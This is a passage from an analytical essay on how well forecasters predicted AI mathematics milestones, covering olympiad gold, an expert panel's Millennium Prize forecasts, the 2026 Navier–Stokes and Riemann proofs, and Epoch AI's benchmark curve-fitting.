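These views are compatible. An AI system that can sometimes solve a problem of a given difficulty is still far from solving five of them in one sitting. The easy exam paper does weaken the result as evidence of a sudden jump. Forecasters also could not tell from the harder sixth problem how close the systems were to solving it.

Other questions about the same event had different answers. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records a prediction market with a million dollars of trading, whose rules relied on two named competitions to confirm a win. Neither competition had confirmed one, and traders were paying 99.9 cents on the dollar for "No" after both companies had announced their golds. Metaculus' question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also stayed open, with a median forecast of August 2026.

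A third question, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), covered only models that the public could use. Before the 2025 contest, the median forecast was December 2025. Although AI had already reached the gold-medal standard, the median later moved to July 2026 because OpenAI was keeping its model private for several months.

### Why the early forecasts were low

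The most obvious explanation is a lack of data. In mid-2021 only a couple of models had scores on MATH, all of them very low, which gave forecasters little basis for extrapolating a trend. But scores on an earlier benchmark had risen quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who had looked at what usually happens to scores on new benchmarks would have assigned a higher probability to a large jump.

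But although a shortage of data is a reason for a wide distribution in a forecast, it doesn't explain why so many people were wrong in the same direction. Nor does it explain the Manifold market, where traders had plenty of results to use by July 2025 and the probability was moving the wrong way.

New training methods explain more of the progress. Minerva, a large language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI staff credited its gold-medal result to new general-purpose techniques and said that it had surprised people inside the company, according to statements collected by the software developer Simon Willison. If insiders did not expect the result, outsiders could hardly have predicted its date, though they could have known that several approaches were available. AlphaProof came within a point of gold using formal proofs,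 and the 2025 systems reached gold with proofs written in prose, which suggests that the milestone did not depend on a single invention.

The same staff also pointed to the third explanation, using more computing power when the model answers. The simplest version is a majority vote among a model's repeated answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single answer will probably be wrong, but the most common of a hundred answers will be right about 99% of the time, without any further training. Minerva's record relied on this kind of voting. Forecasters who treated a model's benchmark score as fixed overlooked this way of raising it.

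Voting among attempts doesn't work for olympiad proofs because two correct proofs are rarely identical, so a system needs another way to judge which attempt is sound. AlphaProof could check its proofs in Lean, while OpenAI had to make its model better at tasks whose results are hard to check. Extra computing therefore probably helped win the gold only because training methods had also improved, and no public breakdown shows how much each contributed.

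The last explanation is that forecasters underrated how hard the laboratories would try. Christiano noted in 2022 that investment in automated theorem proving had been low, and said a gold medal would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on the slow growth of models. The market's behaviour fits this explanation, since its price jumped when DeepMind showed that it was working on the problem and sank when there were no announcements. By the final week, traders were largely guessing whether a company would enter and announce a result, while two companies were working in private.

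Secrecy also affected the benchmark forecasts, because OpenAI had already achieved a result that others were still trying to predict. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

Christiano gave a more personal explanation in 2025. People tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines, and he thought he had done so at first. Progress in the following years was also near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so the later miss was not mainly due to this bias. His account seems fair, though a 90th-percentile outcome is close enough to an 8% forecast that he could also say he was unlucky.

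### Did time horizons predict the gold?

OpenAI presented the result as the next step in a regular series, measured by how long a top human needs for a problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (primary-school word problems), one minute for MATH, ten for the AIME (an American qualifying contest), and 100 for the IMO. This resembles the time-horizon method, which forecasts AI progress from the length of tasks that systems can complete.

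The series looks neat, but it has no dates in it. To get a forecast, take the 50% score on MATH in mid-2022 as a horizon of one minute. Reaching 100 minutes requires 6.6 doublings. The prediction then depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Predicted date of a 100-minute horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 months | September 2024 |
| 5.5 months | July 2025 |
| 7 months | May 2026 |

Only the middle row gives the right olympiad, and anyone choosing that row now has the benefit of hindsight. The one-minute estimate for a MATH problem is also rough, and if the true figure is two minutes, the date in the last row moves to late 2025. A 50% success rate on olympiad problems would earn about 21 points, well short of a gold.

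One commenter did try this kind of reasoning beforehand, in the discussion of the 2023 even-odds bet. The commenter set the difficulty of school problems at 1 and olympiad problems at 100, rated GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10, and noted that the pattern "suggests GPT-5 for IMO". The commenter found this uncomfortable and looked for reasons to doubt it. OpenAI's experimental model won its gold just before the company released GPT-5, so the guess was close. However, the commenter had rated the two models by eye and did not predict a year.

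Task length therefore gave a sensible order for the milestones and a range of dates that included 2025, which is still a better forecast than 2.3%. A superforecaster in 2022 who considered all doubling times from four to seven months equally plausible would have predicted a gold medal around the 2025 olympiad, but nobody had yet measured those doubling times carefully. The first systematic study came out in March 2025, when Manifold traders could already base their forecasts on the silver medal.

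### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. The broadest check comes from 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, about events between six months and more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy reviewed these and found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated several other indicators, such as growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

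The 2022 tournament shows a similar split outside AI. Its participants underestimated progress in language models and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Benchmark scores can leap when one laboratory publishes a paper, as scores on MATH did on a single day in 2022, whereas cheap hydrogen and computing power both require factories.

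Across the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of past trends, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. On MATH, such an extrapolation would have failed badly. A forecaster who responded to the MATH result by moving every AI prediction a few years earlier would have improved their benchmark forecasts but worsened their forecasts about papers and computing.

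## The Millennium Prize Problems and the chance of an AI proof

The seven Millennium Prize Problems are much harder than olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. All seven were unsolved when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025. That August, a month after the olympiad golds, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI would help to solve another. The panel's estimates, one superforecaster's full reasoning and the outcome are public, so we can follow this forecast from start to finish.

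### LEAP's panel and its question

Earlier surveys of AI experts often asked vague questions, paid people the same however accurate they were, and seldom returned to the same group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, designed to avoid these weaknesses. LEAP puts five or six questions to the same people about once a month. Participants see the resolution criteria and any historical data before they answer, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and there are extra prizes for accuracy under scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward honest forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

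The institute invited people a government would probably consult, such as much-cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and analysts at policy institutes. By autumn 2025, 339 experts had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes the 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

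People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked for a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave the under-represented groups more weight, and the results barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the laboratory staff who answered were less busy, or less optimistic, than their colleagues.

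The Millennium question was part of the second survey, which 277 experts and 58 superforecasters completed between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The answer is yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution that an AI found, or that people found with substantial help from AI. For the help to count as substantial, a majority of five mathematicians from the relevant field would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

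LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' answers:

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of experts, at most | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Highest quarter, at least | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| Highest tenth, at least | 45% | 65% | 95% |

The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost identical to the experts', and the public largely agreed with both. But forecasts varied widely within the groups. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a solution at least a 50% chance, while another quarter gave it at most 10%.

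### A base rate for famous problems

Many of the more sceptical panellists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. To turn that record into a forecast, assume that every open problem has the same chance of being solved in any year. The problems then have a half-life of h years, the time in which half of a large collection of them would fall. One problem survives for T years with probability 2^(−T/h). If n problems fall independently of one another, all of them survive with probability 2^(−nT/h), so:

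chance of at least one solution = 1 − 2^(−nT/h)

We can estimate h by counting the years that each problem has spent on the list. Six problems stayed open from 2000 to 2025, which makes 150 problem-years. Grigori Perelman solved the seventh, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002, which adds two more. One solution in 152 problem-years corresponds to a half-life of 152 × 0.693, or about 105 years. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the six remaining problems is 8% over two years, 18% over five and 45% over fifteen.

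Mayland, the superforecaster whose work on driverless taxis appeared earlier, objected to counting from 2000 because the problems are much older than the prize. ChatSlide's *OpenAI Cracked Navier-Stokes. Next Target* (2026) lists the years in which they were first posed, which range from 1859 to 1971. Counting from those years gives one solution in 624 problem-years and cuts the five-year chance to about 5%. However, counting from 2000 is fairer, because Clay chose problems that were still open then. A problem solved in 1980 could not have been on the list, so every year before 2000 was bound to count as a failure.

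The estimate still rests on a single solution. By the usual statistical standard (a 90% interval), one success in 25 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a twentieth of the observed rate to nearly five times it. The five-year chance could then be anything from 1% to about 60%, which covers most of the opinions on the panel.

A base rate set by human mathematicians might also not apply to AI. That rate depends on how many people work on a problem and how fast they develop new techniques, and both change slowly. A company can start thousands of copies of a model in a day, and its next model may be much better. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a model that can solve one of these problems may be able to solve several. However, the base rate counts proofs by anyone, while LEAP's question counts only those that needed AI, so a forecaster who expected AI to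 remain a minor aid should have given a probability well below 18%.

The median expert's forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60% are close to the 8%, 18% and 45% estimated from the human record. This is probably partly a coincidence. The optimists mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI made them irrelevant, and the median came out at 20% because they were grouped with people who said 10%.

### How Mayland reached 2%, 40% and 80%

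Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute in an interview that he began with the wording. "Substantially assist" seemed subjective to him even with a panel of judges, so he allowed some uncertainty for a generous interpretation. The word "solved" mattered more, and he took it to mean that Clay had accepted the solution. He looked up Clay's rules, which say that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

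On that reading, the answer could be "yes" by the end of 2027 only if someone published a solution before the end of 2025 and Clay approved it almost as soon as the two years were up. Mayland lowered his forecast to 2%, and noted that Clay had taken over seven years to recognise Perelman's proof. He enjoyed finding the rule because it let him give a nearly certain answer where others were guessing.

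He had little evidence for the later dates. He knew from the base rate that progress was slow. He thought the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, was a little closer to the Millennium problems than the olympiad was. At the time, AI systems were solving fewer than 10% of the problems in that part. But he didn't know how much weight to give any benchmark, since a Millennium problem takes deep thought over very long periods. He also noted Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century might not be as hard for a computer.

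The largest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and described a team of 20 people who had been working on it for three years. Mayland took the remark seriously, even though Hassabis, as a chief executive, had an interest in sounding optimistic. He also thought there was a good chance of extremely capable AI by 2040, which would make these problems easier.

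In his pre-mortem, he considered that he might have overestimated how hard the problems were for machines, or that he might have believed too much of the industry's publicity and progress would stall. He thought his forecast was more likely to be too low, since DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the systems would not get worse. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Because of the two-year rule, Mayland's 40% for 2030 implies at least a 40% chance that somebody would publish a solution by the end of 2028, which makes his forecast bolder than it looks. He was surprised that the medians were only half as high, and guessed that others had missed Hassabis's remark or had given more weight to Clay's detailed rules.

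Hassabis's year and a half ended in July 2026 without a proof. Two months later, OpenAI announced a proof for the problem the press had named. Mayland was right to treat Hassabis's remark as evidence that a solution might be near, even though a different company found it.

### What the other panellists expected

The optimists on the panel also cited Hassabis, the olympiad golds and rising scores on FrontierMath. They argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, and the result can be used to train the system. They expected present models to be good enough when combined with human collaborators and tools such as Lean. One of them compared the Riemann hypothesis to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved by reducing the problem to a large number of cases that a computer could check.

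The sceptics thought that olympiad problems had little in common with open problems. A contestant has an afternoon and can rely on known techniques, but people have spent whole careers on a Millennium problem without solving it. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could get new results by applying known methods, but only results that the best mathematicians would find very easy. Others expected a solution to require new mathematical theories, and therefore a new kind of AI. One argued that training a model beyond expert level is hard because somebody has to supply problems and a way to reward good answers. Another saw no economic reason for a company to build the necessary abilities. The president of the Clay Institute had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

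Forecasts from elsewhere varied at least as much:

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small play-money market | July 2025 | AI solves a problem by the end of 2029 | 55% |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | An independent AI proof appears in a journal before 2030 | 27% |
| LEAP's median expert | August–September 2025 | Clay reports a solution with substantial AI help by the end of 2030 | 20% |
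| Mayland | Late 2025 | The same | 40% |

The market figure comes from Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose loose wording probably explains some of the difference. A further question on Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), avoids dates almost entirely. In November 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%.

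According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a problem in May 2026 that had been open for 80 years. Even so, in June 2026 the median date in the Metaculus forecast of an independent proof was four months later than it had been in August 2025, and the chance of a proof before 2030 had barely changed. The question has few forecasters, and some may not have looked at it for months, so the small change does not show that they thought the news was unimportant.

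### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, which one can set to 1, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side is the total force on it. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. Viscosity evens out the motion, while the term (u·∇)u can concentrate it. If the concentrating effect is strong enough, the speed at some point becomes infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. A real fluid can't reach infinite speed, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at a blowup.

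For the Navier–Stokes problem, Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements: two that the flow always stays smooth, and two that it can break down under a smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of both breakdown statements in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, its core shrinking as it speeds up, while the total energy stays finite. The difficulty was making the terms of the equation grow without limit while cancelling precisely enough that the remaining force stays smooth.

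OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they decided to try the new model on all six that remained, along with some easier problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

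The company divided its agents into groups that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth and others that it breaks down. The agents first succeeded on one of the easier problems. Nearly 100 of them, working for about 50 hours, showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the rest. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

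The agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them had started. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work. That is an upper limit, because the effort began with far fewer agents. But agents can do so much work in parallel that the number of years a problem has stood open is a poor guide to how long machines will need to solve it.

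Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most specialists searched for a blowup with computer simulations, they built one by hand, combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into a flow that breaks down. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and Clay's problem requires a smooth one. The step left for AI was to make the combined force smooth.

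The panel's sceptics were therefore partly right, because humans invented the central strategy and the agents extended it. But the sceptics had also said that top mathematicians would find such extensions easy, and the people who knew the method best had tried and failed to find this one.

### A dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same approach for about a year with the help of AI models from both companies. Buckmaster says in Howlett (2026), *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, that progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved a blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. He also says that OpenAI began its attempt only after hearing about this work, and that the company did not answer when he asked whether it had trained its model on their sessions in Codex,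 OpenAI's coding tool.

OpenAI acknowledges the rumour and recognises that the pair were first to prove their Euler result. It denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

The dispute matters to forecasters. If the pair's drafts helped train the model, some of its skill at this problem came from a year of expert work on it, and forecasters should expect less of the model on questions where no expert has done such work. However, OpenAI says the two proofs differ considerably, and the Euler results are not the same.

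### November 2026

Buckmaster and Alpöge produced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that hardly anyone noticed, because on the same day Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

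He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. There is no version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), so it is hard to tell whether the proof contains the kind of new theory that the sceptics on LEAP's panel thought AI could not create.

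AI had now played a decisive part in solving two Millennium problems in under three months. If problems were solved independently, at the rate humans had managed since 2000, the chance of two or more solutions in one year would be about 1 in 1,600. That rate had been a reasonable starting point for forecasts in 2025, but still using it for the four remaining problems would mean ignoring strong evidence that the rate had changed.

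### Solved in 2026, resolved later

LEAP's question for 2027 may still resolve "no". Clay's two-year wait begins only when a solution appears in a qualifying publication, and OpenAI put its proof on its own website. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, the wait would last until September 2028. On Mayland's reading, the capability arrived 15 months before the deadline, but the question still resolves "no".

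The published criteria are looser than that. They require a credible report from Clay of a solution, and don't mention the prize or the two-year wait. If Clay publicly accepted a proof in 2027, the answer could be yes, long before any award. The median expert's 10% for 2027 makes more sense on this reading, because on the strict one it would have meant a 10% chance that someone would publish a solution within about four months of the survey. Many experts either did not know the rule or did not think it applied.

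Traders made a similar mistake about the prize itself. An automated market summary from Octagon AI shows the price of an award "before 2028" falling from 40% to 16% in a day in early February 2026. Under Clay's rules, it was already too late to publish a solution in time, so even 16% was much too high.

The outcome for 2030 is also open. The two-year rule only requires publication by the end of 2028, though several sceptics on the panel wrote that it made 2030 almost impossible. The answer would be "no" only if the delay were closer to the one for the Poincaré conjecture, which would take Navier–Stokes to late 2033. Computer checking should shorten the argument over whether the proof is correct. But OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, so it has less reason to go through the formalities, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can read may be hard to publish in a journal.

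These details could reverse the ranking of the forecasters. The table gives the Brier score for each possible resolution:

| | 2027 "yes" | 2027 "no" | 2030 "yes" | 2030 "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert (10%, 20%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland (2%, 40%) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If Clay is slow and the 2030 question resolves "no", the median expert will score better than Mayland on it, though Mayland was closer to the truth about AI. Scoring forecasters on the date of the proof would better show which of them understood the technology. Suppose the experts meant their 2027 figures as forecasts of a proof by then. The expert at the 75th percentile gave it 20%, and the expert at the 25th percentile gave it 3%. An observer who had trusted both equally should now trust the more optimistic one almost seven times as much.

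Metaculus requires the AI to work independently, so Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof. The Navier–Stokes agents found their argument without a mathematician steering each step, but OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved the agents to it and passed ideas between groups. A strict judge could say that this was not independent work, and the question would then stay open even though an AI system had already solved a Millennium problem.

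### The decision to try

None of the forecasts separated two things that had to happen: someone had to make a serious attempt, and the attempt had to succeed.

chance of a proof = chance of a serious attempt × chance that it succeeds

Suppose a new model would have a 50% chance of solving at least one Millennium problem if a company spent several million dollars on the attempt, and there is a 20% chance that a company will make such an attempt in the coming year. The chance of a proof that year is then 10%. If a rumour raises the chance of an attempt to 90%, the chance of a proof rises to 45%, even though the model has not improved.

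Something like this happened in September 2026, when a false rumour of success led OpenAI to a real proof within days. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem, which is not on Clay's list. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after completing its own proof.

The rumour probably did not change the date by years, because OpenAI had just seen a large improvement in its model's mathematical ability and would have had reason to test it on famous problems before long. A difference of a few months matters little for a forecast about 2030, but whether anyone at OpenAI heard the rumour could have decided the outcome of a forecast about the end of September 2026.

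Willison (2026) compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone else to find it with AI agents. Knowing that a solution exists makes the search look more worthwhile and hints at which problems are within reach. If mathematics now works the same way, one group's progress will make others more likely to attempt the same problem, and proofs will arrive in bursts.

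The decision also depends on cost. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, and Willison calculates that the same amount of text would have cost a customer about $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are more than the prize, which OpenAI does not want. The panellist who saw no economic reason to work on these problems was thinking of what a solution would sell for. OpenAI said it published the proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, but a famous proof is also very good advertising for a company that sells AI models.

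Forecasters could see some of this in 2025. DeepMind had kept 20 people on Navier–Stokes for three years, so at least one serious attempt was already under way, and Mayland gave that fact more weight than any benchmark. Forecasters could not see that a rival would be able to work on all six problems at once and move its agents to whichever looked most promising. Neither OpenAI nor anyone forecasting that one of the problems would be solved had to know in advance which one it would be.

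## Epoch AI's projection of scientific benchmarks to 2030

In September 2025, the month LEAP's panellists finished forecasting, the research institute Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It covers software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, and forecasts only abilities in which AI systems were already making measurable progress. For every field except weather, the researchers extended a curve of past benchmark scores. LEAP's panellists could not do this when they forecast a Millennium proof, because no partial scores led up to it.

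Epoch AI trusted these curves because the computation used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It looked for a shortage of money, chips, electricity or data that would stop this growth before 2030 and found none that it thought decisive. Training the largest models of 2030 would then use about 1,000 times as much computation as in 2025. More computation usually raises a benchmark score once models have begun to do better than chance, so Epoch AI expected scores to keep rising.

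### Fitting the curve

Epoch AI chose benchmarks relevant to a field of research, collected published scores, and kept only those that were plausibly records when they came out. It then rescaled each score so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance:

rescaled score = (score − chance) ÷ (perfect − chance)

On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.2.

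The next step is to fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and then levels off towards the maximum:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here s is the rescaled score, t the date in years, m the date at which the curve reaches one half, and k its steepness. The formula is easier to use when rearranged:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = k(t − m)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and it rises by k each year. Two scores are enough to determine the line. Suppose the record was 20% last year and is 40% now. The log-odds have risen from −1.39 to −0.41, so k is 0.98. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 2.60 higher than now, so the record would reach 90% in about 2.60 ÷ 0.98 = 2.7 years.

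If last year's record had been only 10%, the log-odds would have risen by 1.79 in a year, and the wait for 90% would fall to about 1.5 years. A lower past score gives an earlier forecast because the systems must have improved faster to reach the same 40%.

Finally, the researchers added a 90% interval, which allows for the scatter of scores around the curve and for uncertainty in k and m. They warned that the real uncertainty is greater, because they assumed that scores follow a sigmoid and that the pace of improvement stays the same.

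The pace had recently changed. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The fit uses only dates and scores, so a curve drawn through results from before and after the change would probably rise too slowly.

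### Why early scores make the fit fragile

Near the bottom of the scale, a small gain in points is a large gain in log-odds. Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds about as much as going from 41% to 59%. On a test of 300 problems, going from 2% to 4% takes six more right answers, so a few lucky ones can move the projected date by months.

A late-2024 jump in scores shows how much the starting point matters. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the record on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in Python software, it raised the record from 55% to 71.7%. Epoch AI gives both sets of figures, along with the best scores at the end of 2025. The table treats each late-2024 score as the start of a simple two-point curve:

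| Benchmark | Score in late 2024 | Score at the end of 2025 | Curve reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (before o3) | 40.7% | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 24% (with o3) | 40.7% | April 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (before o3) | 80.9% | August 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (with o3) | 80.9% | June 2027 |

The two FrontierMath dates are more than two and a half years apart, although the starting scores were records within weeks of each other. Fitting a curve to many records reduces this sensitivity to the starting score but doesn't remove it, because a new benchmark has few records and most of them are low. The method's past forecasts have been more accurate once scores reached the middle of the range.

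### FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model submits its answer as a short computer program, so another program can mark it. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a small group of exceptionally difficult problems.

In September 2025, Epoch AI projected that AI could solve benchmarks like FrontierMath as early as 2027, but progress was faster. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that the record was 50% at some point in the first half of 2026, and that the benchmark's makers expected saturation within a year or two. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored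 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September, solving 40 of the 41 non-public problems.

For mid-June 2026, the two-point curve that starts from 2% gives 77% on the main set, while the one that starts from 24% gives 49%. The actual score was 87%, so a forecaster who discarded the 2% as obsolete would have been much further off.

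The scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't strictly comparable, however. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that fixed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the 2025 scores were probably too low, and some of the later rise came from the corrections. But on the new version alone, the Tier 4 record rose from 88% to 98% in about three months.

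Such errors also affect the fit, because they make a perfect score unattainable. If a fifth of the answers in the earlier example had been wrong, the maximum score would have been 80%. The scores of 20% and 40% would then be a quarter and a half of the maximum, and the projected time to reach 90% of it would be 2.0 years instead of 2.7. Epoch AI knew that its benchmarks might contain errors but expected them to make little difference, because most scores were still far below the maximum that errors would allow.

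OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give its models an unfair advantage. An earlier result showed no sign of this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 it did not.

### Software, biology and weather

Epoch AI expected AI to progress fastest in software. It projected that AI would solve SWE-bench in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours each. The starting code scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1.

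By the end of 2025, models had little room left to improve on SWE-bench Verified. The best single model had solved 80.9% of the problems, and all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87%. Epoch AI also cites analyses suggesting that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty.

The best RE-Bench score was then 1.13, based on five of the seven tasks, but nobody knows the highest possible score. Epoch AI assumed a ceiling of 1.5 in its 2025 projection and noted that the choice had little effect at that stage. The choice soon mattered more. A curve through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and the later score of 1.13 reaches 90% of the ceiling in September 2026 if the ceiling is 1.5, or in June 2027 if it is 1.82, the average of the estimated limits for the individual tasks.

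Epoch AI also projected that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language. Some of the closest evidence from 2026 comes from Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on it, almost triple the 22.4% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Given such a large gain from one model to the next, AI seems likely to reach the projected ability before 2030.

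AI has progressed more slowly in biology. The 2025 projections covered two biology benchmarks. PoseBusters-v2 tests whether a program can predict how a small molecule binds to a protein, and the researchers counted only results where the program had to find the binding pocket itself. They expected AI to solve this benchmark within a few years. ProtocolQA consists of questions about laboratory procedures, posed here without multiple-choice options. The researchers expected AI to solve it by 2030, but with large uncertainty.

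Results on related tests suggest that AI had not fully mastered either skill in 2026. Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE still got half of the least familiar drug complexes wrong. Among general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 59.9%. On GeneBench Pro, a genetics benchmark, the score rose from 32.3% to 37.1%. The same upgrade had greatly improved results on scientific software. This pattern supports the order in which the researchers expected the fields to advance, but it can't confirm their dates for the two benchmarks.

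Epoch AI also cautioned that AI could solve PoseBusters years before it can make reliable predictions for a new drug target. Methods that did well on public docking tests struggled to beat chance in a trial with a broader set of small molecules, and gave many false positives when used to predict whether two arbitrary proteins interact.

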